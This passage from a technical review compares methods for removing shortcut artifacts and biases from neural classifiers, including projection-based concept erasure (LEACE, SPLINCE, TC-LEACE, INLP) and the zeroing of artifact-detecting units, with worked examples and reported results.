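
Both versions raised a vision transformer's accuracy on the poisoned ISIC images only from 27% to 30%, and fine-tuning against the same CAV reached only 31%. The problem is probably the direction or the layer, not the condition for applying the correction. For the heart recordings, P-ClArC did not reduce accuracy on clean recordings, so making it reactive had no benefit. In recordings with noise, both versions reduced false diagnoses of an enlarged left ventricle from 43% to 2%.

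Pahde also co-wrote the R-ClArC paper, so these tests are not independent. Delzer and Bender left R-ClArC out of their comparison because the method was too recent.

### Other triggers and other edits

The size of the edit's effect can itself serve as a trigger. Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, ran each text through both the original and an edited classifier and measured how far the predicted probabilities differed:

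$$B(x)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{\hat p_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the original probability of class $c$ and $\hat p_c$ the edited one. They used the edited prediction only if $B(x)$ exceeded a threshold, which they chose so that it selected between 1% and 15% of validation texts. The edit was LEACE, which removes the information about a concept that a linear classifier could read from the activations.

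One task was to tell nurses from surgeons by their biographies without relying on gender. The unedited classifier was 96.7% accurate and scored 90.4 for fairness, where 100 means equal recall for men and women. Applying LEACE to every text, at each linear layer of the classifier's head, lowered accuracy to 64.0% and fairness to 77.3. Applying it selectively gave 93.2% accuracy and a fairness score of 96.7.

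Which tweets were edited mattered in a second task, classifying tweets as happy or sad without relying on the writer's dialect. With LEACE applied in the last hidden layer, editing the 15% of tweets with the highest $B(x)$ raised a combined score for accuracy and fairness from 70.7 to 79.8 on a balanced test set. Editing a random 15% raised it only to 73.3.

This trigger needs no artifact detector when the model is in use, but a large change can mean either that the edit removed a bias or that it damaged the input. With the FunnyBirds backdoor in ResNet18, P-ClArC apparently changes the prediction for every clean class 1 bird, so a trigger based on change would select all of these birds, which R-ClArC should leave alone.

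Conditions can also switch parts of an edit on or off separately. Activation steering adds a fixed direction to a language model's hidden states as it generates text. CAST steers only when the hidden state is sufficiently aligned with a condition direction, much like the artifact condition. The later *GAPS* (2026) gives each neuron its own gate, which depends partly on whether the neuron's current activation fits the unwanted concept better than the desired one. If a projection were gated this way, any closed gate would leave part of the artifact's component in place.

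Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) come closer to the strategy condition in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*. They compare the audited model's heatmaps with those of two other models, one trained to predict the shortcut attribute and one trained for the task on balanced data. They then group images in which the shortcut appears in similar regions. Suppressing those regions inside the network and amplifying the task-relevant ones generally reduced the performance gaps between groups of images. In most cases, this worked best when guided by maps for each group. But a developer who can train the balanced model may prefer to use it directly.

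In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) also choose the layer separately for each image. They run a network on an image with and without a visual cue, then replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the version without it. This reverses most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but eventually stops working in later ones, because the cue has influenced activations at other locations.

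Their correction method, Evidence Reset, trains a selector to choose a layer before that point, or to make no correction. A second trained module fills in the activations at the cue's location from their surroundings, while the classifier stays fixed. The method needs a mask showing where the cue is in every new image, which is easy to make for a watermark in a fixed corner but harder for a band-aid. Their finding doesn't rule out projection in a late layer, since P-ClArC can remove the artifact's direction at all positions, including those the cue's influence has reached.

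## Choosing a projection that spares the task

R-ClArC edits only the inputs that meet its conditions, but those inputs still lose whatever the projection removes. Most work on better projections comes from natural language processing, where the concept is usually a person's gender or dialect and the edit comes just before a final linear layer. Researchers often retrain that layer after the edit. P-ClArC keeps the original head, so gains that depend on retraining may not carry over.

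### Projecting repeatedly

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed INLP because a new classifier can often still detect a concept after a single projection. Each new weight vector is at right angles to the earlier ones, so with all of them scaled to length 1, $k$ rounds amount to

$$P=I-\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_iw_i^\top .$$

In the earlier two-unit example, with activation $(t+n,\ n)$, INLP erases both the artifact signal $t$ and $n$, which the task may need. Projecting out the first classifier's weights $(1,-1)$ leaves $t/2+n$ in both units. A second classifier can still detect $t$ there, and projecting out its weights $(1,1)$ sets both units to zero.

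In a test on word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%. Ravfogel and colleagues also removed the writer's dialect from a classifier of happy and sad tweets, then refitted its last layer. Accuracy fell only from 76% to 75% when dialect and mood were uncorrelated, but from 84% to 67% when 80% of the happy tweets came from one dialect group and 80% of the sad ones from the other. If the test tweets had the same imbalance, some of that loss occurred because the classifier could no longer use dialect to predict mood, but Kumar and colleagues' proof that INLP mixes or damages task features suggests that such damage also contributed.

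A single projection may be enough. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, projected out the difference between the two groups' mean activations (the pattern-CAV). This single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP did better on a test of gender associations, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender.

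### When no linear classifier can detect the artifact

One projection can be enough because hiding an artifact from linear classifiers only requires equal means. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that the following statements are equivalent, and call the property linear guardedness:

- The mean activation is the same with and without the artifact.
- The activations have zero covariance with the artifact label $t$.
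- No linear classifier for $t$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

For a yes-or-no label, the pattern-CAV is the difference between the two means. The covariance is proportional to it, so one is zero exactly when the other is.

Now suppose both means equal $\mu$, and a linear classifier gives the score $s=w^\top a+b$. For a convex loss $\ell$, Jensen's inequality states that the average loss is at least the loss at the average score:

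$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(s,t)\mid t]\ \ge\ \ell\big(\mathbb{E}[s\mid t],t\big)=\ell(w^\top\mu+b,\,t).$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that always gives the score $w^\top\mu+b$. Averaging over both values of $t$ shows that the linear classifier can't have a lower loss than this constant classifier.

The converse can be shown for cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. The best constant guess assigns every input the probability $p=\Pr(t=1)$. At this guess, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is $\mathbb{E}[(p-t)a]=-\mathrm{cov}[a,t]$. If the covariance isn't zero, moving the weights a small step along it lowers the loss, so some linear classifier beats the constant guess.

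The guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy. Suppose a unit's value is 1 in three quarters of the images with the artifact and −3 in the rest. In images without the artifact, the value is −1 in three quarters and 3 in the rest. The mean is zero in both groups, yet the rule "positive means artifact" is right 75% of the time. If the model's head is linear, guardedness ensures only that the head's average score is the same with and without the artifact. A nonlinear head may still recover the artifact.

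An edit $h(a)=Pa+b$ changes the covariance $\mathrm{cov}[a,t]$ to $P\,\mathrm{cov}[a,t]$, so it guards the artifact exactly when $P$ maps the pattern-CAV to zero. Orthogonal projection along the pattern-CAV always does this. Projection along a filter-CAV does it only if the two CAVs are parallel, so it fails in the two-unit example, where they are 45 degrees apart. The guarantee holds for the data used to fit the CAV but may not hold exactly for new data.

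### What an oblique projection saves

Many different projections map the pattern-CAV to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) picks the one that changes the activations least on average, measured by squared distance. Let $c=\mathrm{cov}[a,t]$, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the activations. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the general formula of Belrose and colleagues simplifies for one yes-or-no artifact to

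$$h(a)=a-c\,\frac{w^\top(a-\mu)}{w^\top c},\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}c .$$

Here $w$ is the filter-CAV without a penalty, and $c$ points along the pattern-CAV. LEACE therefore uses the filter-CAV to measure how much of the artifact is present and subtracts that amount along the pattern-CAV. Replacing $w$ with $c$ in the formula gives the orthogonal projection.

In the two-unit example, if $t$ and $n$ are independent and equally often $1$ and $-1$, then $c=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,-1)$. The orthogonal projection turns $(t+n,\ n)$ into $(0,n)$, which deletes the noise in unit 1 along with the artifact. LEACE produces $(n,n)$. It can remove the artifact alone because unit 2 equals the noise in unit 1, so $n$ remains available to a head that relied on it in unit 1. The average squared change is 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for LEACE.

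LEACE moves both groups to the overall mean $\mu$. For a model with a fixed head, it makes sense to replace $\mu$ with P-ClArC's clean average $z$. A constant shift doesn't affect the covariance, so LEACE's guarantee still holds.

Belrose and colleagues compared projections by removing part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun, from language models. In one layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information detectable. They also edited every layer of LLaMA 7B without changing its weights. Prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection that gives the same guarantee. Removing random directions had no effect. However, their orthogonal projection had no constant term, so it set the removed components to zero instead of their mean, which can itself harm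 the model's predictions.

Unlike orthogonal projections, oblique ones can lengthen an activation. In some models, editing every layer with LEACE made the activations grow until the output was unusable. Mixing in some of the orthogonal projection fixed this and kept the guarantee.

Refitting the classifier after erasing a concept can undo part of the benefit. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representation of short biographies, the accuracy of an apparently unchanged profession classifier fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical difference in recall between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the difference to 0.158. The refitted classifier may have picked up gender differences within professions, which LEACE doesn't remove.

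### When the artifact and the class are correlated

The orthogonal projection and LEACE both subtract along the pattern-CAV, which tilts towards the task when the labels are correlated. As in the earlier example, suppose unit 1 carries the artifact label $t$ and unit 2 carries the class label $y$. Each label is $1$ or $-1$ equally often, and the two agree in 80% of inputs. The pattern-CAV then points along $(1,0.6)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The table gives the activation after each edit, including two explained below.

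| Edit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $t$ | $y$ |
| Orthogonal, pattern-CAV | $-0.44\,(y-0.6t)$ | $0.74\,(y-0.6t)$ |
| LEACE | $0$ | $y-0.6t$ |
| SPLINCE | $0.94\,(y-0.6t)$ | $1.56\,(y-0.6t)$ |
| Orthogonal, pattern-CAV fitted within classes | $0$ | $y$ |
| TC-LEACE | $0.6y$ | $y$ |

Before the edit, the artifact had no effect on a head that reads only unit 2. After LEACE, the artifact lowers that head's score for the class it usually accompanies. The score of a positive input goes from 1 to 0.4 if the artifact is present and to 1.6 if it is absent.

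*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves that every projection with LEACE's guarantee has this problem. One of the paper's datasets contains 19,237 chest X-rays, some showing a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, and classifiers are known to use the tube as a shortcut. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

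Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, whether or not there is a tube. Its average is then 0.88 over images with a tube and 0.11 over the rest. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal, so the edited score must either stop separating the diagnoses on average or depend on the tube within at least one diagnosis. If the diagnoses stay 1 apart and the tube shifts the score equally in both, the tube must lower the score by 0.77.

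For shortcut removal, only the dependence between activations and artifact within a class matters, since correct predictions will always correlate with an artifact that accompanies the class. TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), which He and colleagues propose for this reason, computes the covariance between activations and artifact separately in each class and projects out the resulting directions, at most two for two classes. The edit needs no class label for new inputs.

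They trained new classifiers on the edited activations of several image networks. On the X-rays, TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that a linear classifier lost through LEACE. Within a diagnosis, the tube was about as hard to detect as it was after LEACE, which is a modest result because it was still detectable after both methods.

TC-LEACE assumes that both classes contain images with and without the artifact. If band-aids occur only beside moles, the data contains no information about how they affect images of melanomas, and the guarantee covers only images of moles. A pattern-CAV fitted within one class has the same limitation.

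### Preserving the covariance with the task

SPLINCE adds a constraint to LEACE. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, look for the smallest change that satisfies

$$P\,\mathrm{cov}[a,t]=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\mathrm{cov}[a,y]=\mathrm{cov}[a,y].$$

With $W=\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, their solution is

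$$P=W^{-1}V(U^\top V)^{-1}U^\top W .$$

The columns of $U$ span the rescaled directions at right angles to $Wc$. Those of $V$ span $W\,\mathrm{cov}[a,y]$ and all directions at right angles to both covariances. For one artifact and two classes, this is the LEACE formula with a different $w$:

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(c-k\,c_y),\qquad c_y=\mathrm{cov}[a,y],$$

where $k$ is chosen so that $w^\top c_y=0$. The edit still subtracts along the pattern-CAV, but its measure of the artifact no longer responds to the task direction.

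In the table, SPLINCE restores the strength of the task signal by amplifying $y-0.6t$, but the unwanted $-0.6t$ remains because preserving the total covariance with $y$ doesn't guarantee the same predictions. The amplification grows with the correlation between $y$ and $t$. If the labels agree in 95% of inputs, unit 2 becomes $5.3\,(y-0.9t)$, and if they always agree, no solution exists.

The orthogonal projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all leave the same combination of $y$ and $t$. Holstege and colleagues prove that whenever projections remove the same directions, refitting a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights gives identical predictions. The choice among such projections matters when the penalty is substantial or when the head stays fixed, as in P-ClArC.

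One of their experiments shows the difference. They removed gender from BERT representations of biographies covering 28 professions, and measured accuracy and the recall gap between men and women, both in per cent.

| Edit | Accuracy, classifier kept | Gap, kept | Accuracy, refitted | Gap, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 14.2 | 81.6 | 14.2 |
| Orthogonal projection | 78.4 | 13.3 | 81.5 | 12.9 |
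| LEACE | 81.1 | 12.1 | 81.6 | 13.1 |
| SPLINCE | 81.1 | 12.4 | 81.6 | 13.3 |

When the classifier was kept, the orthogonal projection lowered accuracy by about three points, while LEACE and SPLINCE lowered it by almost nothing. Refitting the classifier made all three equally accurate. SPLINCE had no real advantage over LEACE here, perhaps because gender is only weakly correlated with most of the professions.

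A second experiment used only the label "professor" and varied its correlation with gender. When the two labels agreed in 90% of the training texts, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the task covariance and the orthogonal projection kept 0.1%, while SPLINCE keeps all of it by design. After a refit with a penalty, SPLINCE had better overall and worst-group accuracy than the other two methods when the correlation was strong. With a very weak penalty, the differences vanished, as the proof implies.

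The amplification occurs in language models with fixed weights. Holstege and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in a word's factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. Applying LEACE to the last layer lowered this factor to 12.1, while applying SPLINCE there raised it to 24.3. Applying SPLINCE to the last nine layers raised it to 78.2. The model kept the factual information, but its predictions depended on it far more than before. Applying SPLINCE to more layers also lowered accuracy on a task of matching pronouns to professions.

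### Estimating the artifact and task directions together

Another approach is to find a better direction for the artifact in the first place. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, train one logistic regression for the artifact and one for the task at the same time, and require their weight vectors to be at right angles:

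$$\min\ \sum_i \ell(w_t^\top a_i+b_t,\,t_i)+\ell(w_y^\top a_i+b_y,\,y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_t^\top w_y=0 .$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. One pair of directions may not be enough, so the algorithm has two nested loops. The inner loop projects out task directions until none is left, so that the next artifact direction is free of them. The outer loop then saves that artifact direction, removes it from the original activations and starts again. The outer loop accepts an artifact direction only if that direction predicts the artifact better than a majority guess and better than it predicts the task. The final edit removes only the accepted artifact directions.

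The method depends on the artifact and class directions being at right angles. This holds in the table's example, where the artifact and the class have separate units. If a network represents the two along overlapping directions, the constraint leaves part of the artifact in place. The method also loses the guarantee of linear guardedness.

Holstege and colleagues refitted a linear classifier after every projection and tested it on data without the correlation. On Waterbirds and CelebA, their method was more accurate than INLP and LEACE, especially when the training correlation was strong. On sentence pairs in which exclamation marks were correlated with contradiction, it did only about as well as LEACE.

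They also edited a language model that had seen no exclamation marks during its training on the task, so nothing in that training would have led it to rely on them. A precise edit should leave this model's accuracy unchanged, as joint estimation did. The other methods lowered accuracy more as the correlation in the data used to fit them increased.

### CAVs trained to be orthogonal

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* applies a similar idea to pattern-CAVs and tests it with P-ClArC. The researchers fit CAVs for many labelled concepts and then adjust them together to minimise

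$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\lVert CC^\top-I\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term is the pattern-CAV regression. The rows of $C$ are the CAVs, so the second term sums the squared overlaps between them. Selected pairs, such as an artifact and a concept that often accompanies it, can receive extra weight. If $\alpha$ is very large, the CAVs end up at right angles but no longer represent their concepts.

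In the example with correlated labels, the CAVs for artifact and class point along $(1,0.6)$ and $(0.6,1)$. Rotating them away from each other by equal angles until they are orthogonal gives the correct directions, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, because the two signals are equally strong. If the class signal were three times as strong, the same method would reduce the error in the artifact's CAV from 61 degrees to 25. Projecting out the rotated CAV would still leave part of the artifact and remove part of the task signal.

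For the P-ClArC test, the researchers trained a VGG16 to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs. They put a timestamp on 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others. To create a second artifact correlated with the timestamp, they added a white box to 50% of the timestamped images and 10% of the rest. They then fitted CAVs for the timestamp, the box and CelebA's 40 labelled attributes.

The unedited model did poorly when every test image had a timestamp. P-ClArC with the ordinary pattern-CAV improved this only slightly and, as mentioned earlier, lowered accuracy on clean images. With the orthogonalised CAV, the model did well on both the clean and the timestamped test sets without refitting.

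The 40 attributes include blond hair, the class the model was predicting, so the adjustment also pushed the timestamp's CAV away from that class. This may explain much of the recovered accuracy on clean images. Orthogonalising the timestamp's CAV only against the box's might give a smaller gain.

Heatmaps for the ordinary timestamp CAV also highlighted the box, while those for the orthogonalised CAV concentrated on the timestamp. In a separate test with an image generator, adding the ordinary "necktie" direction to a face also added a moustache and glasses. The orthogonalised direction added the necktie and changed other features much less. These examples suggest that the method separates correlated concepts, but the P-ClArC result comes from one network and one inserted artifact.

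### Matching the method to the data

The last column of the table lists what researchers did with the final classifier in the tests above or, for the pattern-CAV, in P-ClArC.

| Method | Labels needed | Guarantee on the fitting data | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Artifact | None before it converges | Refitted |
| Orthogonal projection, pattern-CAV | Artifact | Linear guardedness | Kept |
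| LEACE | Artifact | Linear guardedness, smallest average change | Kept and refitted |
| TC-LEACE | Artifact and task | Linear guardedness within each class | Newly trained |
| SPLINCE | Artifact and task | Linear guardedness, task covariance unchanged | Kept and refitted |
| Joint subspace estimation | Artifact and task | None | Refitted |
| Orthogonalised CAVs | Artifact and related concepts | None | Kept |

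With only a few dozen examples of the artifact, a pattern-CAV is the safest choice, preferably computed from pairs of images that differ only in the artifact, so that the direction doesn't tilt towards the task. LEACE and SPLINCE also need the covariance matrix of the whole layer, which has over 130,000 distinct entries for 512 channels, but developers can estimate it from a much larger set of ordinary images because it doesn't require artifact labels. More labelled examples still help. He et al. show that the squared difference in means that remains on new data is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples and grows with the number of units.

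If the artifact is only weakly correlated with the class, LEACE with the clean average as its reference point seems the best replacement for an orthogonal projection in front of a fixed head. It needs no task labels and little extra computation. None of these tests applied it to a convolutional network with an artifact like a band-aid, so it should be compared with ordinary P-ClArC on both clean and poisoned images.

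When the artifact and the class are strongly correlated, the artifact direction should come from comparisons within a class, as in TC-LEACE or a class-matched pattern-CAV. Joint estimation and orthogonalised CAVs are worth trying if some overlap remains and the related concepts are labelled. SPLINCE is riskier here if the head stays fixed, because it amplifies the remaining signal most when the correlation is strong. If the artifact appears in every image of one class and nowhere else, none of these methods can separate it from the class without new images.

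## Finding and zeroing the units that respond to an artifact

Developers can prune the individual units that respond most to the artifact by setting their outputs to zero, instead of projecting out a direction that mixes all of a layer's units. This edit is easy to check because a person can look at the images that activate each unit, but it also removes those units' responses to everything else.

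The procedure has five steps:

1. Score each unit in the chosen layer by how strongly it responds to the artifact.
2. Rank the units and silence the few with the highest scores.
3. Measure accuracy on clean and on poisoned images, separately for each class.
4. Score the remaining units again and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Discard the versions whose clean accuracy falls below a limit set in advance, keep the remaining one with the best poisoned accuracy, and test it on new images.

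Silencing a unit doesn't change the other units in its layer, so step 4 requires new scores only if the scores depend on later layers or the edit covers several layers. Silencing the same number of random units is a useful control, since silencing many units can change predictions regardless of which ones are chosen.

### Overlap with labelled regions

Network dissection compares the part of an image where a unit is active with the part that shows a known concept. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They scaled each unit's responses up to the size of the image and chose a threshold $t_u$ that the unit exceeds at 1% of all positions in all images. The score is the overlap between the two regions divided by their combined area, or intersection over union:

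$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\Pr[\,s_c(x,p)=1\ \text{and}\ a_u(x,p)>t_u\,]}{\Pr[\,s_c(x,p)=1\ \text{or}\ a_u(x,p)>t_u\,]}.$$

Here $a_u(x,p)$ is the unit's response at position $p$ of image $x$, and $s_c(x,p)$ is 1 where the image shows concept $c$. A separate segmentation network marked 1,825 concepts. Each unit received the label of the concept it matched best, provided the match was at least 4%.

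IoU scores look low even for good detectors. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer matched airplanes with an IoU of only 9.0%, but a threshold on its peak response separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on other objects, so guessing gives 50%.

An artifact can score low because it is rare. If it covers a share $q$ of all positions in the image set, the IoU can't exceed the smaller of $q$ and 0.01, divided by the larger. A watermark that appears in one image out of a hundred and covers 2% of that image has $q=0.0002$, so even a perfect detector scores at most 2% and falls below the cut-off. If half the images have the watermark, $q$ is 0.01 and the limit rises to 100%. The scoring set should therefore contain many images with the artifact.

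### Units that differ from the rest of the layer

Dissection requires someone to know the artifact and mark where it appears. DORA (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) needs neither marks nor a dataset. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image activates one unit as strongly as possible. After making a few such images for every unit, it compares how the units respond to each other's images.

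Let $\mu^i_j$ be the average response of unit $j$ to the images made for unit $i$. The distance between the two units is

$$d(i,j)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(1-\cos(r_{ij},r_{ji})\big)},\qquad r_{ij}=(\mu^i_i,\mu^i_j),\quad r_{ji}=(\mu^j_i,\mu^j_j).$$

If each of two units responds to its own images with 10 and to the other's with 6, the cosine is 0.88 and the distance is 0.24. If neither responds to the other's images, the distance is 0.71. To search for artifacts, Bykov and colleagues used a version of this distance that compares the responses of the whole layer instead of two units. A standard outlier detector then finds the units that are unusually far from their neighbours.

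In the last hidden layer of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the detector flagged six of the 512 units. The images made for one of them, unit 154, contained shapes like Chinese characters. To test the unit, the researchers added seven random Chinese characters to a copy of each of 998 photographs. Unit 154 separated the copies from the originals with an area under the curve of 0.94. Several of its nearest neighbours also responded to the characters. When the researchers fed the images made for this group of units back into the network, it often predicted "carton", a class in which Chinese watermarks are common.

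In a DenseNet121, the top 1% of units included a detector for Chinese characters, but the researchers had to flag the top 3.5%, or 35 units, to find one for Latin text. After they fine-tuned all of the network's weights on chest X-rays, the Latin text detector's area under the curve fell only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. A developer who starts from a pretrained network can therefore inherit its watermark detectors.

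However, an outlier unit is only a candidate artifact detector. In CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, one of the six flagged units responded to white backgrounds, while the others seemed to detect rare but natural concepts. Bykov and colleagues also note that an artifact affecting many units would no longer look unusual. They found units that detect watermarks but did not test the effect of silencing them. Silencing unit 154 alone would probably leave much of the watermark signal in its neighbours.

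### Activation differences and attributions

If a developer can add the artifact to images, the simplest score for a unit is how much adding it changes the unit's activation on average. This score is the unit's entry in the pattern-CAV, so the advice about image pairs and matched classes also applies.

As with a direction, a unit's contribution to a linear head's logit depends on its outgoing weight as well as its activation. A unit whose activation rises by 4 with a weight of 0.01 adds 0.04 to the logit, while one that rises by 1 with a weight of 0.8 adds 0.8. For units that don't feed directly into the head, an attribution method can estimate this contribution.

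Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022), in *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, instead score units by their influence on a gap between two groups of patients. One of their measures is the difference in sensitivity, which for an artifact label $t$ would be

$$\mathrm{EOD}=\Pr(\hat y=1\mid y=1,\,t=0)-\Pr(\hat y=1\mid y=1,\,t=1).$$

This gap is $0.886-0.191=0.695$ for the colour patches that Nauta and colleagues pasted beside malignant lesions. Marcinkevičs and colleagues make the gap differentiable by replacing the yes-or-no predictions with the model's output probabilities. A unit's score is the average derivative of the gap with respect to the unit's value before the ReLU.

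This score can miss the units that matter most. Suppose a unit feeds directly into the output with weight $w_j$. Leaving aside the final conversion to a probability, its score is proportional to

$$w_j\,\big(\Pr(\text{unit active}\mid t=0)-\Pr(\text{unit active}\mid t=1)\big),$$

where both probabilities refer to positive images. A unit that is 1 without the patch and 5 with it is active either way, so its score is zero. With a weight of $-0.8$, though, it lowers the logit by 3.2 when the patch appears. The conversion to a probability makes the score nonzero, but two always-active units with equal weights still get the same score even if only one responds to the patch. The product of weight and activation change doesn't have this problem.

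### Zero or the average

The constant that replaces a silenced unit affects every input, like the reference point in P-ClArC. Suppose a unit is 2 on clean images and 6 on images with the artifact, and a quarter of the images have the artifact. Its average is 3. If its outgoing weight is 0.5, silencing it changes the logit as follows:

| Value put in its place | Clean image | Image with artifact | Average over all images |
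|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 3 (average of all images) | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 (average of clean images) | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |

All three values remove the artifact's effect by closing the gap of 2 between the logits of clean and artifact images. The resulting logits differ only by a constant, which acts like a change of bias. Zeroing the unit lowers the average logit by 1.5, and zeroing 20 such units would lower it by 30. Setting the unit to its overall average avoids this shift, but only the clean average leaves the logits of clean images unchanged.

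The choice between zeroing a unit and setting it to its mean hardly matters for a watermark detector that is almost always zero on clean images, but it matters more for units that are active most of the time. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, zeroing did less damage, so the mean isn't always safer in a deep network and both are worth trying.

In a two-class classifier, choosing a new decision threshold can correct the shift caused by zeroing units. Marcinkevičs and colleagues do this after every pruning step. They change no weights except those of the zeroed units, but choosing the threshold amounts to refitting one number.

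### How much a few units can matter

Bau and colleagues set units in the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier to zero, without retraining. They first zeroed each of the 512 units on its own and ranked them by how much this worsened the recognition of ski resorts in the training images. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows accuracy on held-out images, in per cent.

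| Units silenced | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important | 64.0 | — |
| 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The first column is balanced accuracy, so silencing 20 units almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise a ski resort. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, which would not have revealed this loss on its own. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes the same problem on a smaller scale. Removing one unit lowered accuracy over 365 scenes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but the drop was uneven across classes.

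These units carried valid evidence, so the experiment did not test artifact removal, but it makes it plausible that a class can depend on an artifact through a few units. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best matched a concept tended to be important to many classes. A unit that seems to detect only stripes may therefore be important to several other classes.

### Removing text from CLIP

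*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports the best result for pruning an artifact. They found that CLIP rated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a text logo in the corner. They used CLIP's features to classify eight kinds of truck from ImageNet, then tested the classifier again with a logo inserted into every image. To correct the classifier, they removed the channels in an early layer that responded most to text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

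| Features | Original images | Logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| CLIP without text channels | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 |

The edit recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy and did not reduce accuracy on the original images. Kauffmann and colleagues wanted to repair the shared model once instead of correcting every classifier built on it, so they probably trained a new truck classifier on the edited features. If so, the result is only weak evidence about zeroing channels while keeping the classifier head fixed.

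Any side effects of pruning a shared model also reach the other applications built on it. Text is a distraction when classifying trucks, but another developer may need it to recognise street signs with CLIP. Channels this early in the network may also respond to fine strokes in general, and a test on eight kinds of truck reveals little about whether other tasks depend on them. The researchers found other shortcuts in CLIP, such as a focus on human faces in photographs of fish, but tested channel removal only for text.

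### Misleading labels in a land-cover classifier

An automatic label can misdescribe a unit's role in the task. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) used one model to caption the images that most activate a unit and a language model to summarise the captions into candidate labels. They then generated images for each candidate and chose the label whose images activated the unit best. They labelled the units of a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-cover classes, and zeroed all the layer 4 units whose labels shared a theme.

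| Units silenced | Share of layer 4 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.26% |
| "Fishing" | 41.65% | 95.26% |
| "Pink" or "purple" | 29.74% | 24.33% |

Zeroing the "fishing" units made no difference in any of the ten classes, to two decimal places. The units were probably inactive on satellite images, since zeroing over 40% of a layer would likely have had some effect if they were active. The researchers had collected the activating images from general photo collections as well as EuroSAT, so the fishing label may describe photographs that the classifier would never see in use. A developer should score units on images from the task itself, or at least check that the units respond to those images.

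Without the "pink" and "purple" units, accuracy fell to zero in six classes, including forest and pasture, but stayed at 88.33% for annual crops and 76% for rivers. Bai and colleagues conclude that these colours are spuriously correlated with the six classes. The evidence for this is weak, because they did not compare the result with silencing a random 30% of the layer, and colour can be a valid cue for land cover. If they set the units to zero, this could also have shifted the logits enough to push most images into the remaining classes.

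A second experiment in the same paper does include random controls, but it refits the classifier. The researchers took a ResNet-18 that extracts features from aerial photographs, removed the units whose labels no other unit shared, and trained a new random forest on the resulting features. Removing 58.98% of layer 4 this way changed accuracy from 71.63% to 72.04%, while removing the same share at random reduced it to 69.95%. When a new classifier can make up for the loss of over half a layer, its accuracy is a poor guide to how much damage the same cut would do with a fixed classifier.

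### Chest X-rays and patient groups

Marcinkevičs and colleagues come closest to the full five-step procedure. At each step they zero a fixed share of the units, choose a new threshold, measure the gap and the balanced accuracy on validation data, and rescore the units. Finally, they keep the version with the smallest gap among those above a minimum accuracy.

In the results on tables of personal data, the loss of accuracy varies. The gap here is the difference between two groups' shares of positive predictions, and balanced accuracy is in per cent.

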